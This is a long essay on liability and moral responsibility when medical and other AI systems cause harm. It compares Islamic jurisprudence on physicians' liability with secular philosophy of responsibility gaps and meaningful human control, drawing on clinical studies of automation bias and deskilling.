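Someone who directly causes a loss normally pays for it, even without fault. Under this rule a surgeon would owe blood money for every patient who died in surgery, but jurists made an exception. *Medical Liability in Medieval Islamic Law and Practice*, a study of the Hanafi tradition, contrasts the physician with other hired workers, who pay for damage to goods that customers give them. The physician is exempt if he has permission and follows accepted professional procedure. Al-Marghinani reasoned that a launderer can judge how hard to beat a cloth, but nobody can be sure how a particular body will bear a wound.

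Shi'i jurists were less lenient. According to WikiShia, many held even a skilled and authorised physician liable, partly because of a report that Ali made a circumciser pay for cutting too much. Others, such as Ibn Idris al-Hilli, excused a skilled and authorised physician who was not negligent. Physicians could protect themselves by getting a release from the patient beforehand. Iran's penal code now excuses a physician who commits no fault, even without a release.

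Ibn al-Qayyim sorted the cases into five classes in a passage published in English as *The Danger of Ignorant People Delving into Medical Issues* (2016).

| Practitioner | Who pays if the patient comes to harm |
|---|---|
| Skilled, has permission and makes no slip, but the treatment itself does harm | Nobody |
| Ignorant | The practitioner, if the patient took him for a real physician. Nobody, if the patient knew he was not |
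| Skilled and has permission, but his hand slips | His *'aqila* (clan) for a third of the full blood money or more, and he himself for less |
| Skilled, thinks the case through and prescribes the wrong medicine | The public treasury or his *'aqila* (Ahmad ibn Hanbal reportedly held both views) |
| Skilled, but operates without permission | The practitioner, in the usual Hanbali view, which Ibn al-Qayyim doubted |

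In the third and fourth classes, the physician has made an honest mistake and has not sinned, but the family still receives money. Some modern jurists award less. A paper for the Doha session, which Ashaari and colleagues attribute to Fayid Muhammad Sa'id of the UK, discusses AI errors in diagnosis and surgery. It holds the doctor and the institution liable only where there was negligence.

### Following a correct recommendation

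Suppose Nadia, an emergency physician, sees a man named Tariq with chest pain. Her hospital has licensed a program that reads scans and suggests treatment. It finds a clot in his lung and recommends a blood thinner. Nadia checks the scan, agrees and gives him the drug. The diagnosis is right, but the drug causes a bleed in his brain, a known risk of the treatment. His case belongs to the first class, so nobody owes him compensation and nobody has sinned.

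Now suppose the person using the program is Tariq's cousin, who has no training and calls himself a doctor. He gives the same drug on the same advice, and Tariq has the same bleed. By the hadith, the cousin must pay. He has also sinned by posing as a physician, and would have done so even if Tariq had recovered. An accurate program therefore does not give its user a physician's protection, because that protection depends on what the person knows.

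Nadia could be liable even though she is licensed. If she were a dermatologist covering a night shift and gave the drug only because the screen recommended it, she would be exceeding the limits of her knowledge, which is al-Khattabi's ground for liability. This resembles the rule about the judge who rules correctly in ignorance, and it supplies a modest version of the missing premise for medicine, that a person may not treat patients on advice they cannot assess. This does not require physicians to reach every diagnosis without help, since they have always consulted one another.

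### Following a wrong recommendation

Suppose instead that Tariq has a tear in his aorta, the main artery from the heart. The program misidentifies the tear as a clot and recommends the blood thinner. Nadia gives it to him, and he bleeds to death.

If a tear was visible on the scan and the physician did not look, she was careless. She is liable and has probably sinned. The hospital shares the liability if it gave her ninety seconds per patient or told staff to follow the AI program. A resolution on physicians' liability from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy makes an institution pay when it fails to meet its commitments, or issues unnecessary instructions that injure a patient.

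If the tear was so faint that a careful colleague would also have missed it, Nadia has not sinned, but jurists would disagree about the money:

- Ibn al-Qayyim's fourth class fits best, and would send the bill to the treasury or her *'aqila*.
- On Sa'id's view nobody pays, because nobody was negligent.
- Abkar Madu's rule would make the manufacturer pay if the program was defective. But a program that is right 98 times in 100 is not obviously defective because it was wrong about Tariq.
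- The papers that liken AI to a riding animal make the operator pay, which could mean Nadia or the hospital.

The Hanafi reason for exempting physicians, that the human body is unpredictable, fits this case badly. Tariq died because of an error in a program that the hospital could have tested, as a launderer can test cloth.

Another approach is to apply the Academy's rule for medical teams, under which each physician answers for his own mistakes and the team leader shares liability if he guided or supervised the others badly. If the program is treated as a junior member of Nadia's team, only her duty to supervise it remains, because the program cannot answer for its own mistakes.

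Several trials have tested how well physicians do this. One of them, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians and planted errors in the suggestions they received for three of the cases.

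The physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of the list in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1 per cent. If these scores average all six cases, the loss on the three altered ones was probably larger. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless.

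Experience only partly protects radiologists against wrong AI suggestions. In an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Software can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71 per cent of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent when they used an AI system that had missed them.

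All of these researchers made AI errors far more common in their experiments than they are in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more realistic trial, in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 readings a pathologist did harm by adopting its error. AI corrected mistakes more often than it caused them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, the researchers found no sign in the doctors' notes that the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments.

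These results make the standard of accepted practice harder to apply. If most competent physicians would have accepted the program's advice, Nadia can argue that her peers would have made the same error. But the Pakistani physicians who received sound suggestions did much better on the same cases, so the error was avoidable. A court that compares her only with colleagues who saw the same wrong advice will excuse almost any mistake if the advice was persuasive enough. It would be fairer to ask what a careful physician would have concluded from the scan itself.

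### Rejecting a correct recommendation

In a third version, the program flags a possible tear and recommends another scan. Nadia thinks Tariq has pulled a muscle and sends him home, where he dies.

Classical law offers less basis for making Nadia pay compensation, since she did nothing to Tariq's body. The Malikis come closest, because they hold a person liable for withholding the thread needed to sew up an abdominal wound if the injured man then dies. Most other jurists would call such a refusal a sin without imposing compensation. But Nadia had accepted Tariq as a patient, and a modern court would ask whether she met her duty of care.

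She has not sinned if she weighed the warning and had a medical reason to reject it, such as an earlier scan that explained the same shadow. If she ignored it because she dislikes taking advice from a machine, she risked Tariq's life out of pride. Sánchez notes that doctors may face liability both for following wrong advice and for disregarding right advice. He cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol recommends that doctors be able to justify either choice by something other than the program's output, and write the reason down. Sokol also reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

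The program's supporters can cite Ibn al-Qayyim. In a report he discusses, two physicians come to treat a wounded man, and Muhammad asks which of them is better at medicine. Ibn al-Qayyim concludes that people should seek help in every craft from whoever is most skilled in it. On some tests, AI now outperforms physicians. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302.

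Access to such a system does not necessarily improve doctors' performance. In an American trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in a trial published that year did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view, but still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

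Accepted practice may also change so that refusing AI becomes a departure from it. A Swedish trial of 105,934 women compared standard mammogram reading by two radiologists with AI-supported reading. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, and the readers' workload fell by 44 per cent with AI support. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group. A clinic that refused such software on principle, and missed cancers as a result, would struggle to defend its refusal as caution.

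### A system with no physician

Suppose Tariq's sister Hala has diabetes. Her hospital photographs her eyes once a year, and software checks the photographs for retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. It finds none and sends her a letter that no doctor has read. The software is wrong, and she loses much of her sight.

In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, one such system detected 87.2 per cent of retinopathy cases without a specialist checking its results. At that rate, a hospital that screened 1,000 people with retinopathy could expect to send about 128 of them a letter wrongly clearing them of the disease.

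On a strict reading of the hadith, the hospital is practising medicine with nobody in the room who is known for it, so it owes compensation to everyone its system harms. On a looser reading, the hospital employs people with the necessary skill, and they exercised it when they chose the software, tested it and decided whom to call back. Sa'id's rule leads to the same result as the looser reading, since a hospital that did all this well would not have been negligent and would owe Hala nothing. The strict reading is more persuasive when software acts on the body, for example by setting insulin doses overnight, because a wrong dose injures the patient directly, whereas the eye test missed an injury the disease was causing.

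The sin, if there is one, belongs to the people who put the system into use without finding out how well it worked. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. The managers could have measured this, but doctors on the wards could not have known it because they saw one alert at a time.

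But software may be the only screening that some patients get. If a district has one eye specialist for half a million people, requiring her to read every photograph would leave most of them unread. The managers would then also answer for the patients whose photographs went unread.

### When the physician's skill fades

The physician's exemption rests on competence, so it matters whether using AI erodes that competence. Sánchez summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was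 not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI software, while they used it, and after its removal. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after, which is no significant change. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent after its removal, which after adjustment was no better than their starting rate.

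The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software, but that would not help a hospital that intends to keep it.

Skill with an AI tool is still skill while the tool is available and works, just as a surgeon is not incompetent because he cannot operate in the dark. But a physician needs her own ability when the system is down, and also to notice when it is wrong. If Nadia could have recognised the tear five years ago and no longer can, she is closer to the ignorant practitioner than her reputation suggests. Her patients cannot tell, because they still know her as a physician. The hospital can find out by regularly testing how its doctors perform without assistance, and al-Khattabi's rule gives it a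 financial reason to do so.

### What the patient agrees to

Permission protects a physician only if the patient knows roughly what he is permitting. Sunnah.global's *Anyone who practices medicine although he is not known to have learned*, a commentary on the medical hadith, says the unqualified man pays because he misled people into accepting treatment he had not mastered. Ibn al-Qayyim applies the same principle in his second class, where a patient who knew the man was ignorant has no claim.

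Tariq agreed to be treated by Nadia, and he did not need a list of her instruments. If she examines the program's recommendation and adopts it, the decision is hers and his permission covers it. If she passes on a result she cannot assess, he is relying on a program while believing he relies on a doctor. Hala is in the same position when she opens her letter. The hospital should have told her that software alone would read the photographs, how often it misses the disease, and whether she could see a specialist instead.

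A notice deep in an admission form that the hospital "may use AI" would not be enough to release it from liability. Ibn al-Qayyim's patient knew that the particular man treating him was ignorant, not just that some practitioners are. The release in Shi'i law would not protect a negligent hospital either, because it covers only harm that occurs without fault.

The same test applies to companies that offer medical advice directly to the public. AbuTaleb and colleagues compare AI developers to physicians, who had to pay for harm they could have foreseen. Someone who asks a general chatbot about a rash, knowing that it is not a doctor, resembles the patient who knowingly consulted an ignorant man. A company that advertises its chatbot as "a doctor in your pocket" can no longer argue in its defence that the user knew it was not a doctor.

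Ibn al-Qayyim argued that if a skilled practitioner removes a growth without permission and the operation was wrong, a guardian's consent could not have made it right, while if the operation was right, there is no wrong to compensate. Few jurists went that far, since people have a say over their own bodies, but his point that consent cannot make a wrong treatment right also applies to AI. If a patient signs a form accepting software that the hospital has never tested, she may lose her claim to compensation, but the managers who offered it to her have still sinned.

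## Accountability before God and the responsibility gap

Suppose Hala's hospital chose its eye-screening software well, tested it, and told her that no doctor would read her photographs. She has still lost much of her sight, but perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Secular philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an autonomous system causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame. They have argued about such gaps for more than twenty years, mostly without mentioning religion. Some conclude, like the Muslim writers, that people should not leave certain decisions to machines.

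### How learning machines weaken blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and are free to choose between alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operating instructions show who had control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

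Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned by looking inside it, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility. Society could either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face this responsibility gap.

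The class is narrower than it looks. Matthias allows that the manufacturer may be to blame for selling the lift without warning buyers of its dangers, and many real failures, including the sepsis program's, involve a fault of that kind. He also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so part of the gap he describes is about money. Islamic law can fill that part with payments from a clan or the public treasury, but the part about blame is harder to fill.

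Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that in war the gap is a reason not to use the machines at all. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. He considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
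- The officer who sent the aircraft accepted some risk, as he would with artillery that may land off target. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame him.
- The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.

Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when no one can be responsible treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives have a right to know who is responsible and why they died. He concludes that using an autonomous weapon is unfair either to the people it may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

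Sparrow supplies a premise that the Islamic argument lacks, at least for war. He argues that delegation is wrong because it leaves deaths that nobody answers for. Most Muslim writers agree with him that the machine cannot bear responsibility, but they take for granted that responsibility then returns to the people behind it. Sparrow thinks that beyond a certain degree of autonomy it would be unjust to hold those people responsible. If the Muslim writers are right, there is no responsibility gap, and his reason for a ban fails.

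Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes choices his commander does not control but is too young to answer for them. Ibn Qudama's rule about a child who kills on a man's orders does not cover Sparrow's case, because nobody ordered the aircraft to bomb those soldiers.

### Four gaps in one letter

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that blame is only one of the things that can go missing. Hala's letter could involve all four of their gaps:

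1. **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame for her lost sight.
2. **Moral accountability.** Her doctors cannot explain to her why the software cleared her.
3. **Public accountability.** If the hospital belongs to the state, citizens cannot get a proper account of how officials came to rely on the software.
4. **Active responsibility.** The engineers and managers do not see it as their job to prevent such harms, or do not know how.

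One proposed remedy for the responsibility gap is meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands it. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

Divine judgment concerns culpability most directly, since it settles what each person deserves. Expecting that judgment might also motivate active responsibility. Divine judgment does much less for the other two gaps, because a patient or a citizen needs an explanation from other people in this life.

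### Philosophers who doubt that there is a problem

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because responsibility takes several forms and one of them will usually apply when blame does not. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, describes his alternative as corrective responsibility, which aims to prevent future harm.

Others assign all the responsibility to human beings. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap "a mirage". It argues that the capacity to govern oneself by norms is all or nothing, and that a system without it cannot take even a small share of responsibility. Designers, deployers and operators therefore carry more. In *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, Radanliev (2026) compares AI with older artificial servants, such as Talos, the bronze guardian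 of Greek myth, and the clay golem of Jewish folklore. He concludes that responsibility belongs to those who design and delegate, and that gaps appear when institutions let it shift to the artefact.

These arguments are close to the first three steps of the Islamic one and have a similar limit. They show that the machine bears no responsibility, but not that some person deserves blame. An earthquake bears no responsibility either, and nobody infers from this that a person is to blame for it.

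Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who worry about responsibility gaps have not said clearly when they occur, and that it is unclear why they matter even if they do. He rejected both of the main worries, that gaps have bad consequences and that they violate the rules of just war. One could add that a woman who goes blind because her district has no screening may have nobody to blame, yet few people would call that a philosophical problem. Hala's case differs in that a hospital told her that her eyes were healthy, and she relied on it. That gives her a reason to expect an answer from somebody, whether or not anybody is guilty.

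John Danaher went further than Königs. In 2016 he had warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm that a robot caused and may settle on a scapegoat. But in 2022 he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and whoever makes them suffers for it. Letting a machine choose spares people that suffering, provided everyone accepts that nobody is responsible.

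A jurist could reply that a doctor who chooses between the patients for good reasons has not sinned, so she has no guilt for the machine to relieve, only distress. Even that relief may be partly an illusion, because someone has to decide whether the machine should favour the younger patient or the sicker one, and that person has made the tragic choice in advance.

### Duties that do not depend on guilt

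Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and walk away. He owes the parents an explanation, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they fully met that duty.

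He then imagines a driverless car that crashes in fog. Carol designed the software, which sped up because it mistook a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, had fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash. In Kiener's example neither person was careless, but both must answer to the victims, and involving more people does not reduce what each must answer for. Muhammad's teaching about bad precedents is similar in that the followers' burdens do not reduce the leader's, although it concerns people who have sinned.

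Goetze makes a related proposal in *Mind the Gap*, that developers must take responsibility for what their systems do, even if none of them is blameworthy, because they are morally entangled with it. But a modern AI system has hundreds of contributors. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite". If a victim can demand an answer from six hundred people, each can reasonably expect someone else to give it.

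Daniela Vacek, a philosopher at the Slovak Academy of Sciences, would give some of the responsibility to AI systems themselves. According to OwnYourAI's *Responsible artificial intelligence?*, a summary of her paper, she relies on role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. Children, guide dogs and companies can have such duties without being full moral agents. A care robot's duties would be those of a human carer, minus any that a machine cannot perform, such as real empathy, plus any that it performs better, such as constant monitoring.

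This does not conflict with step 3 of the Islamic argument, since a hunting dog can do its job badly without sinning. It also does not fill the responsibility gap, because a guide dog that leads its owner into traffic cannot explain itself or make amends. The vocabulary could also help companies shift blame. A care company that says its robot "failed in its responsibilities" sounds rather like the airline that blamed its chatbot.

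### The excuse of honest error

Islamic texts, like Matthias, make blame depend on knowledge and control. Verse 33:5, about calling adopted sons by the wrong father's name, tells believers that they are not to blame for their mistakes, only for what their hearts intend. In 2:286 believers ask God not to punish them if they forget or make a mistake, and in a hadith in Muslim's collection God grants the request. Jurists often quote another hadith, that God has pardoned Muhammad's community for mistakes, forgetfulness and what they are forced to do, although Ahmad ibn Hanbal did not consider it authentic.

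An early military disaster resembles Sparrow's case. Muhammad sent Khalid ibn al-Walid, whose father had offered to carry other people's burdens, to invite the Banu Jadhima tribe to Islam. In al-Bukhari's account, the tribe tried to say that they accepted, but used a word meaning only that they had changed their religion. Khalid killed some of them, took others prisoner, and later ordered his men to kill the prisoners. Umar's son, who was there, refused. When Muhammad heard, he raised his hands and twice declared before God that he was innocent of what Khalid had done. In an early biography, he also sent Ali to compensate the tribe for everything it had lost, down to a dog's bowl.

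Commentators usually excuse Khalid because they think he misunderstood the word, and he kept his command. On that reading, nobody was guilty of murder, yet the families received a public disavowal and payment, which is close to what Kiener asks for. Sparrow could point out that the families could at least have blamed Khalid. His soldiers could also refuse an order, as Umar's son did.

A person can still owe God something after an honest mistake. An accidental killer owes an expiation, which verse 4:92 calls a repentance. Al-Marghinani explained that such a man is not guilty of the sin of killing but is not wholly free of sin, because he could have been more careful before he shot. This suggests that cases in which nobody fell short at all are rarer than Matthias supposed. Jurists disagreed, however, about people who cause a death indirectly. Shafi'is required the expiation from a man whose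 illegally dug well killed someone, and Hanafis did not. By analogy, an engineer whose careless design killed a patient would have to fast as expiation under the Shafi'i view but not the Hanafi one.

If the engineer was as careful as anyone could expect, neither school gives him a sin to atone for.

### What an all-knowing judge would settle

| | Secular argument | Islamic argument |
|---|---|---|
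| Who judges | Courts, employers, the public and the victims | God. Human judges settle compensation and legal penalties |
| What the judge knows | What records, witnesses and experts reveal | Everything, including what each person intended and could have found out |
| What counts as blame | Usually a harm that the person controlled and could have foreseen | A wrong that the person intended or should have avoided |
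| What victims get | An explanation, an apology or money, if they can find someone to ask | Money under the law of compensation, and a settlement with the wrongdoer at the Judgment |

Human judges often fail to find out who did what. Suppose a driverless shuttle hits a cyclist because a braking test was missing. Twelve engineers worked on the test, half have left the company, and each remembers that someone else removed it. An inquiry might never establish how responsible each of them was. People also blame the wrong party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which participants who read about AI failures attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the programmers, users or organisation behind it. In verse 18:49, by contrast, the record of people's deeds leaves out nothing small or great, so for anyone who believes this, no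 evidence is missing.

But complete evidence would not close the gap that Matthias described. Even knowing every fact about the lift, God would find that the manufacturer and the owner had both acted reasonably and were innocent. A Muslim who says that divine judgment leaves no responsibility gap is therefore right that no evidence would be missing, but probably wrong that someone must be to blame.

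Still, an all-knowing judge would narrow the blame gap more than one might expect, because some people deliberately avoid knowing. If a company never checks whether its hiring software rejects disabled applicants, there is no record for a court to find, and its managers can truthfully say they didn't know, but God knows why they didn't. According to Qur'an 75:14–15, a person is a witness against himself, whatever excuses he offers. An error is honest only if the person would have wanted to know the truth, and a human court can seldom prove whether he would have.

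Cases are harder when people foresaw that something would go wrong but not what. A laboratory that releases a model to a billion users can be sure that it will harm some of them. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would wrongly tell some healthy people that they were ill. He thought that insisting on a human expert would be pointless, since the program is meant for places that have none. The designers know that errors will happen, so they cannot plead ignorance. They have to argue that the risk was justified, and if it was, they have not sinned.

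The two arguments also differ over what would make a machine responsible. Sparrow thinks a machine could be responsible if it could suffer in a way that moved people to pity, though he doubts this will happen. An army would gain nothing by using such machines, because their deaths would matter as much as those of human soldiers. On the address view, even a machine that could suffer in this way would not be responsible.

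### What victims are left with

Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, thinks that when a machine decides, victims lose the chance to look a wrongdoer in the eye and say "you have wronged me", which can help them. She thinks that accusing a computer of wronging someone is almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating someone's right to life. She would let computers apply rules that people have made, as a referee does, but not make the rules, because responsibility for a correctly applied rule usually traces back to whoever wrote it. On her view, Hala could ask who decided what the software should count as healthy, and how many missed cases they were willing to accept.

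In Islamic theology, God can make up a victim's loss even when no one is to blame. In a hadith in al-Bukhari's collection, God forgives some of a Muslim's sins for any suffering, even the prick of a thorn. The Mu'tazili Abd al-Jabbar held that God is obliged to compensate innocent suffering, while Ash'aris thought God owes nobody anything but trusted his promise of reward. So a believer in Hala's position can expect God to make up for her blindness whether or not anyone sinned.

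Whether God's judgment can close a responsibility gap depends partly on what responsibility is for. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the debate about gaps to an older dispute over how far responsibility consists in reactions such as resentment and gratitude. If responsibility is only about what people deserve, God's verdict can settle what courts leave unsettled. If it also depends on how people treat one another after a harm, a verdict in the next life cannot replace an answer in this one. Muhammad compensated the Banu Jadhima for their dead rather than leaving the matter to the Last Judgment.

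### When the machine is right

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, describes a loss that occurs even when a machine's decision is correct. She is concerned with people who already have duties to each other, such as a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient. Someone sentenced to life in prison deserves to receive that sentence from a person who endorses it for him in particular and understands what it will do to his life. She calls this recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as persons. A judge who only reports a machine's conclusion does not show it. Handing over such decisions also harms the people who do so, because they gradually stop seeing themselves as responsible for their society.

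Susienka's argument is the closest secular counterpart to the view that a mufti must personally answer for each fatwa, and to the hadith that condemns even a correct verdict given in ignorance. But the judge in the hadith answers to God, while for Susienka he fails the defendant, who she argues has a right to a human decision. A defendant could presumably give up that right if he trusted the software more, but no litigant can release a judge from his duty to God.

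The objection to both is that people do not reliably provide what the argument requires. A judge who gets through eighty files in a morning recognises none of the people in them, and a patient may care more about the right diagnosis than about who takes it to heart. Susienka accepts that a signature is not enough, and cites the worry that people who supervise machines become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a system they barely control. Her argument favours a human decision only where the person has the time and the will to make it properly.

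### Does expecting judgment make people careful?

Even if honest error leaves a gap, the religious argument could be useful in practice if people who expect to answer to God take more care with the systems they release. Some evidence points that way. Baele, Farooq and Ongena (2014) studied more than 150,000 loans in Pakistan and found that borrowers defaulted on Islamic loans less than half as often as on conventional ones, and were less likely to default on them during Ramadan. These patterns may reflect piety, pressure from a religious community, or the kind of customer who chooses an Islamic loan.

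Experiments suggest that religious reminders can affect moral behavior. Aveyard (2014) found that Muslim students in the UAE cheated less on a test if they had heard the call to prayer, though religious words hidden in a puzzle made no difference. Duhaime (2015) found that shopkeepers in Marrakesh gave more to charity while the call was audible, but the effect soon faded. Similar experiments with Western participants have replicated inconsistently.

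None of these people was deciding whether to release software, and nobody seems to have studied believers who do. The findings concern momentary temptations, such as keeping money or copying an answer. A careless release is usually the work of a committee over several months, and each member can feel that the decision belongs to the others. Belief in individual judgment might help there, because under Qur'an 6:164 nobody can use having been one of many as an excuse. This possibility is worth studying, but the verse alone can't show that the belief has this effect.

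Belief in God's judgment may also make people less willing to hold others to account. Laurin and colleagues found in 2012 that believers who had just thought about a powerful God were less willing to punish a wrongdoer at their own expense, apparently because they left the punishment to him. The Murji'a, a Muslim movement of the late seventh and eighth centuries, deferred judgment on grave sinners to God. Their critics accused them of helping unjust rulers by doing so, although some Murji'is joined revolts. A hospital regulator who thinks God will deal with careless managers faces the same temptation to leave them unpunished.

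### What the argument offers people who do not believe it

Someone who does not expect a Last Judgment can still use the idea as a test. Before a release, a team could ask what an all-knowing judge would blame them for, including the checks they chose not to run. This is a stricter test than asking whether anything could be proved against them in court.

The old refusal of al-Walid's offer also applies to Sparrow's problem. An army might respond to that problem by having a general accept blame in advance for whatever its autonomous weapons do. In Islamic terms, the general can promise to pay the victims and explain the attack to them, but he cannot make himself guilty of a massacre he had no part in, and his promise does not make a careless programmer innocent. Most secular accounts of blame would support the same conclusion, because they tie blame to what a person did and knew.

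Other parts of the Islamic argument do not carry over to a secular one. A non-believer has no reason to accept that machines are permanently outside God's address, and will ask instead what a particular machine can understand or feel. Non-believers also cannot count on every hidden fault coming to light. If nobody finds out which engineer removed the braking test, nobody will answer for it. Secular regulators have an additional reason to require developers to log who changed what and when, because they cannot rely on a divine record.

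## Meaningful human control and how well human reviewers work

A log can show who removed a braking test after a crash has happened, but campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted a requirement that would apply before any harm. In about 2013 Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, began asking governments to keep every attack under "meaningful human control". It argued that people must control decisions about lethal force so that they remain morally responsible for them.

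Diplomats quickly adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", perhaps because it committed them to little. Denmark, for example, said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that the phrase lacked a detailed theory, so lawmakers could not write rules based on it and engineers could not design for it.

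The two philosophers began by ruling out some weak kinds of control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on has neither the information nor the options to change what happens. Someone with real options may be unable to use them because they do not understand what the system can do. The bank clerk who confirms every loan refusal within two seconds could be in either position.

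### Tracking and tracing

The theory builds on earlier work by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. This can be true even if outside causes fully explain the act. In that respect the theory is closer to Ash'ari theology, which holds people accountable for acts that God creates, than to views that require an uncaused choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose it partly because it does not imply that responsibility disappears whenever a machine decides. They then treated the machine as part of the process by which people act, which gave them two conditions:

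1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

A system can give correct answers and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in it. The program would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Meeting the condition therefore depends on what the system would do if the relevant facts were different, and a good record on past cases does not establish this.

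The idea of tracing comes from cases like a drunk driver who cannot control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. Most classical jurists reasoned similarly about a man who got drunk by choice, and held that if he divorced his wife while drunk, the divorce took effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to several people, so a designer's understanding can count as well as an operator's.

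Suppose a city runs a driverless shuttle in a walled lane that cyclists cannot enter. The shuttle stops for obstacles and obeys the speed limit, but it cannot predict what cyclists will do. Idris, who manages the service, knows about this weakness, can shut the shuttle down, and knows that people will rightly blame him if it hits someone. The shuttle meets both conditions, although no person decides when it brakes.

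Suppose the city moves the same shuttle to an ordinary street under a new manager. The shuttle fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to a wobbling cyclist, which is a reason to slow down. It also fails the tracing condition, which requires one person to understand both the shuttle's limits and their own responsibility. The engineers know that it handles cyclists badly, but they think that choosing the route was the city's responsibility. The new manager knows that she is responsible, but after half a day's training she believes the shuttle can handle cyclists.

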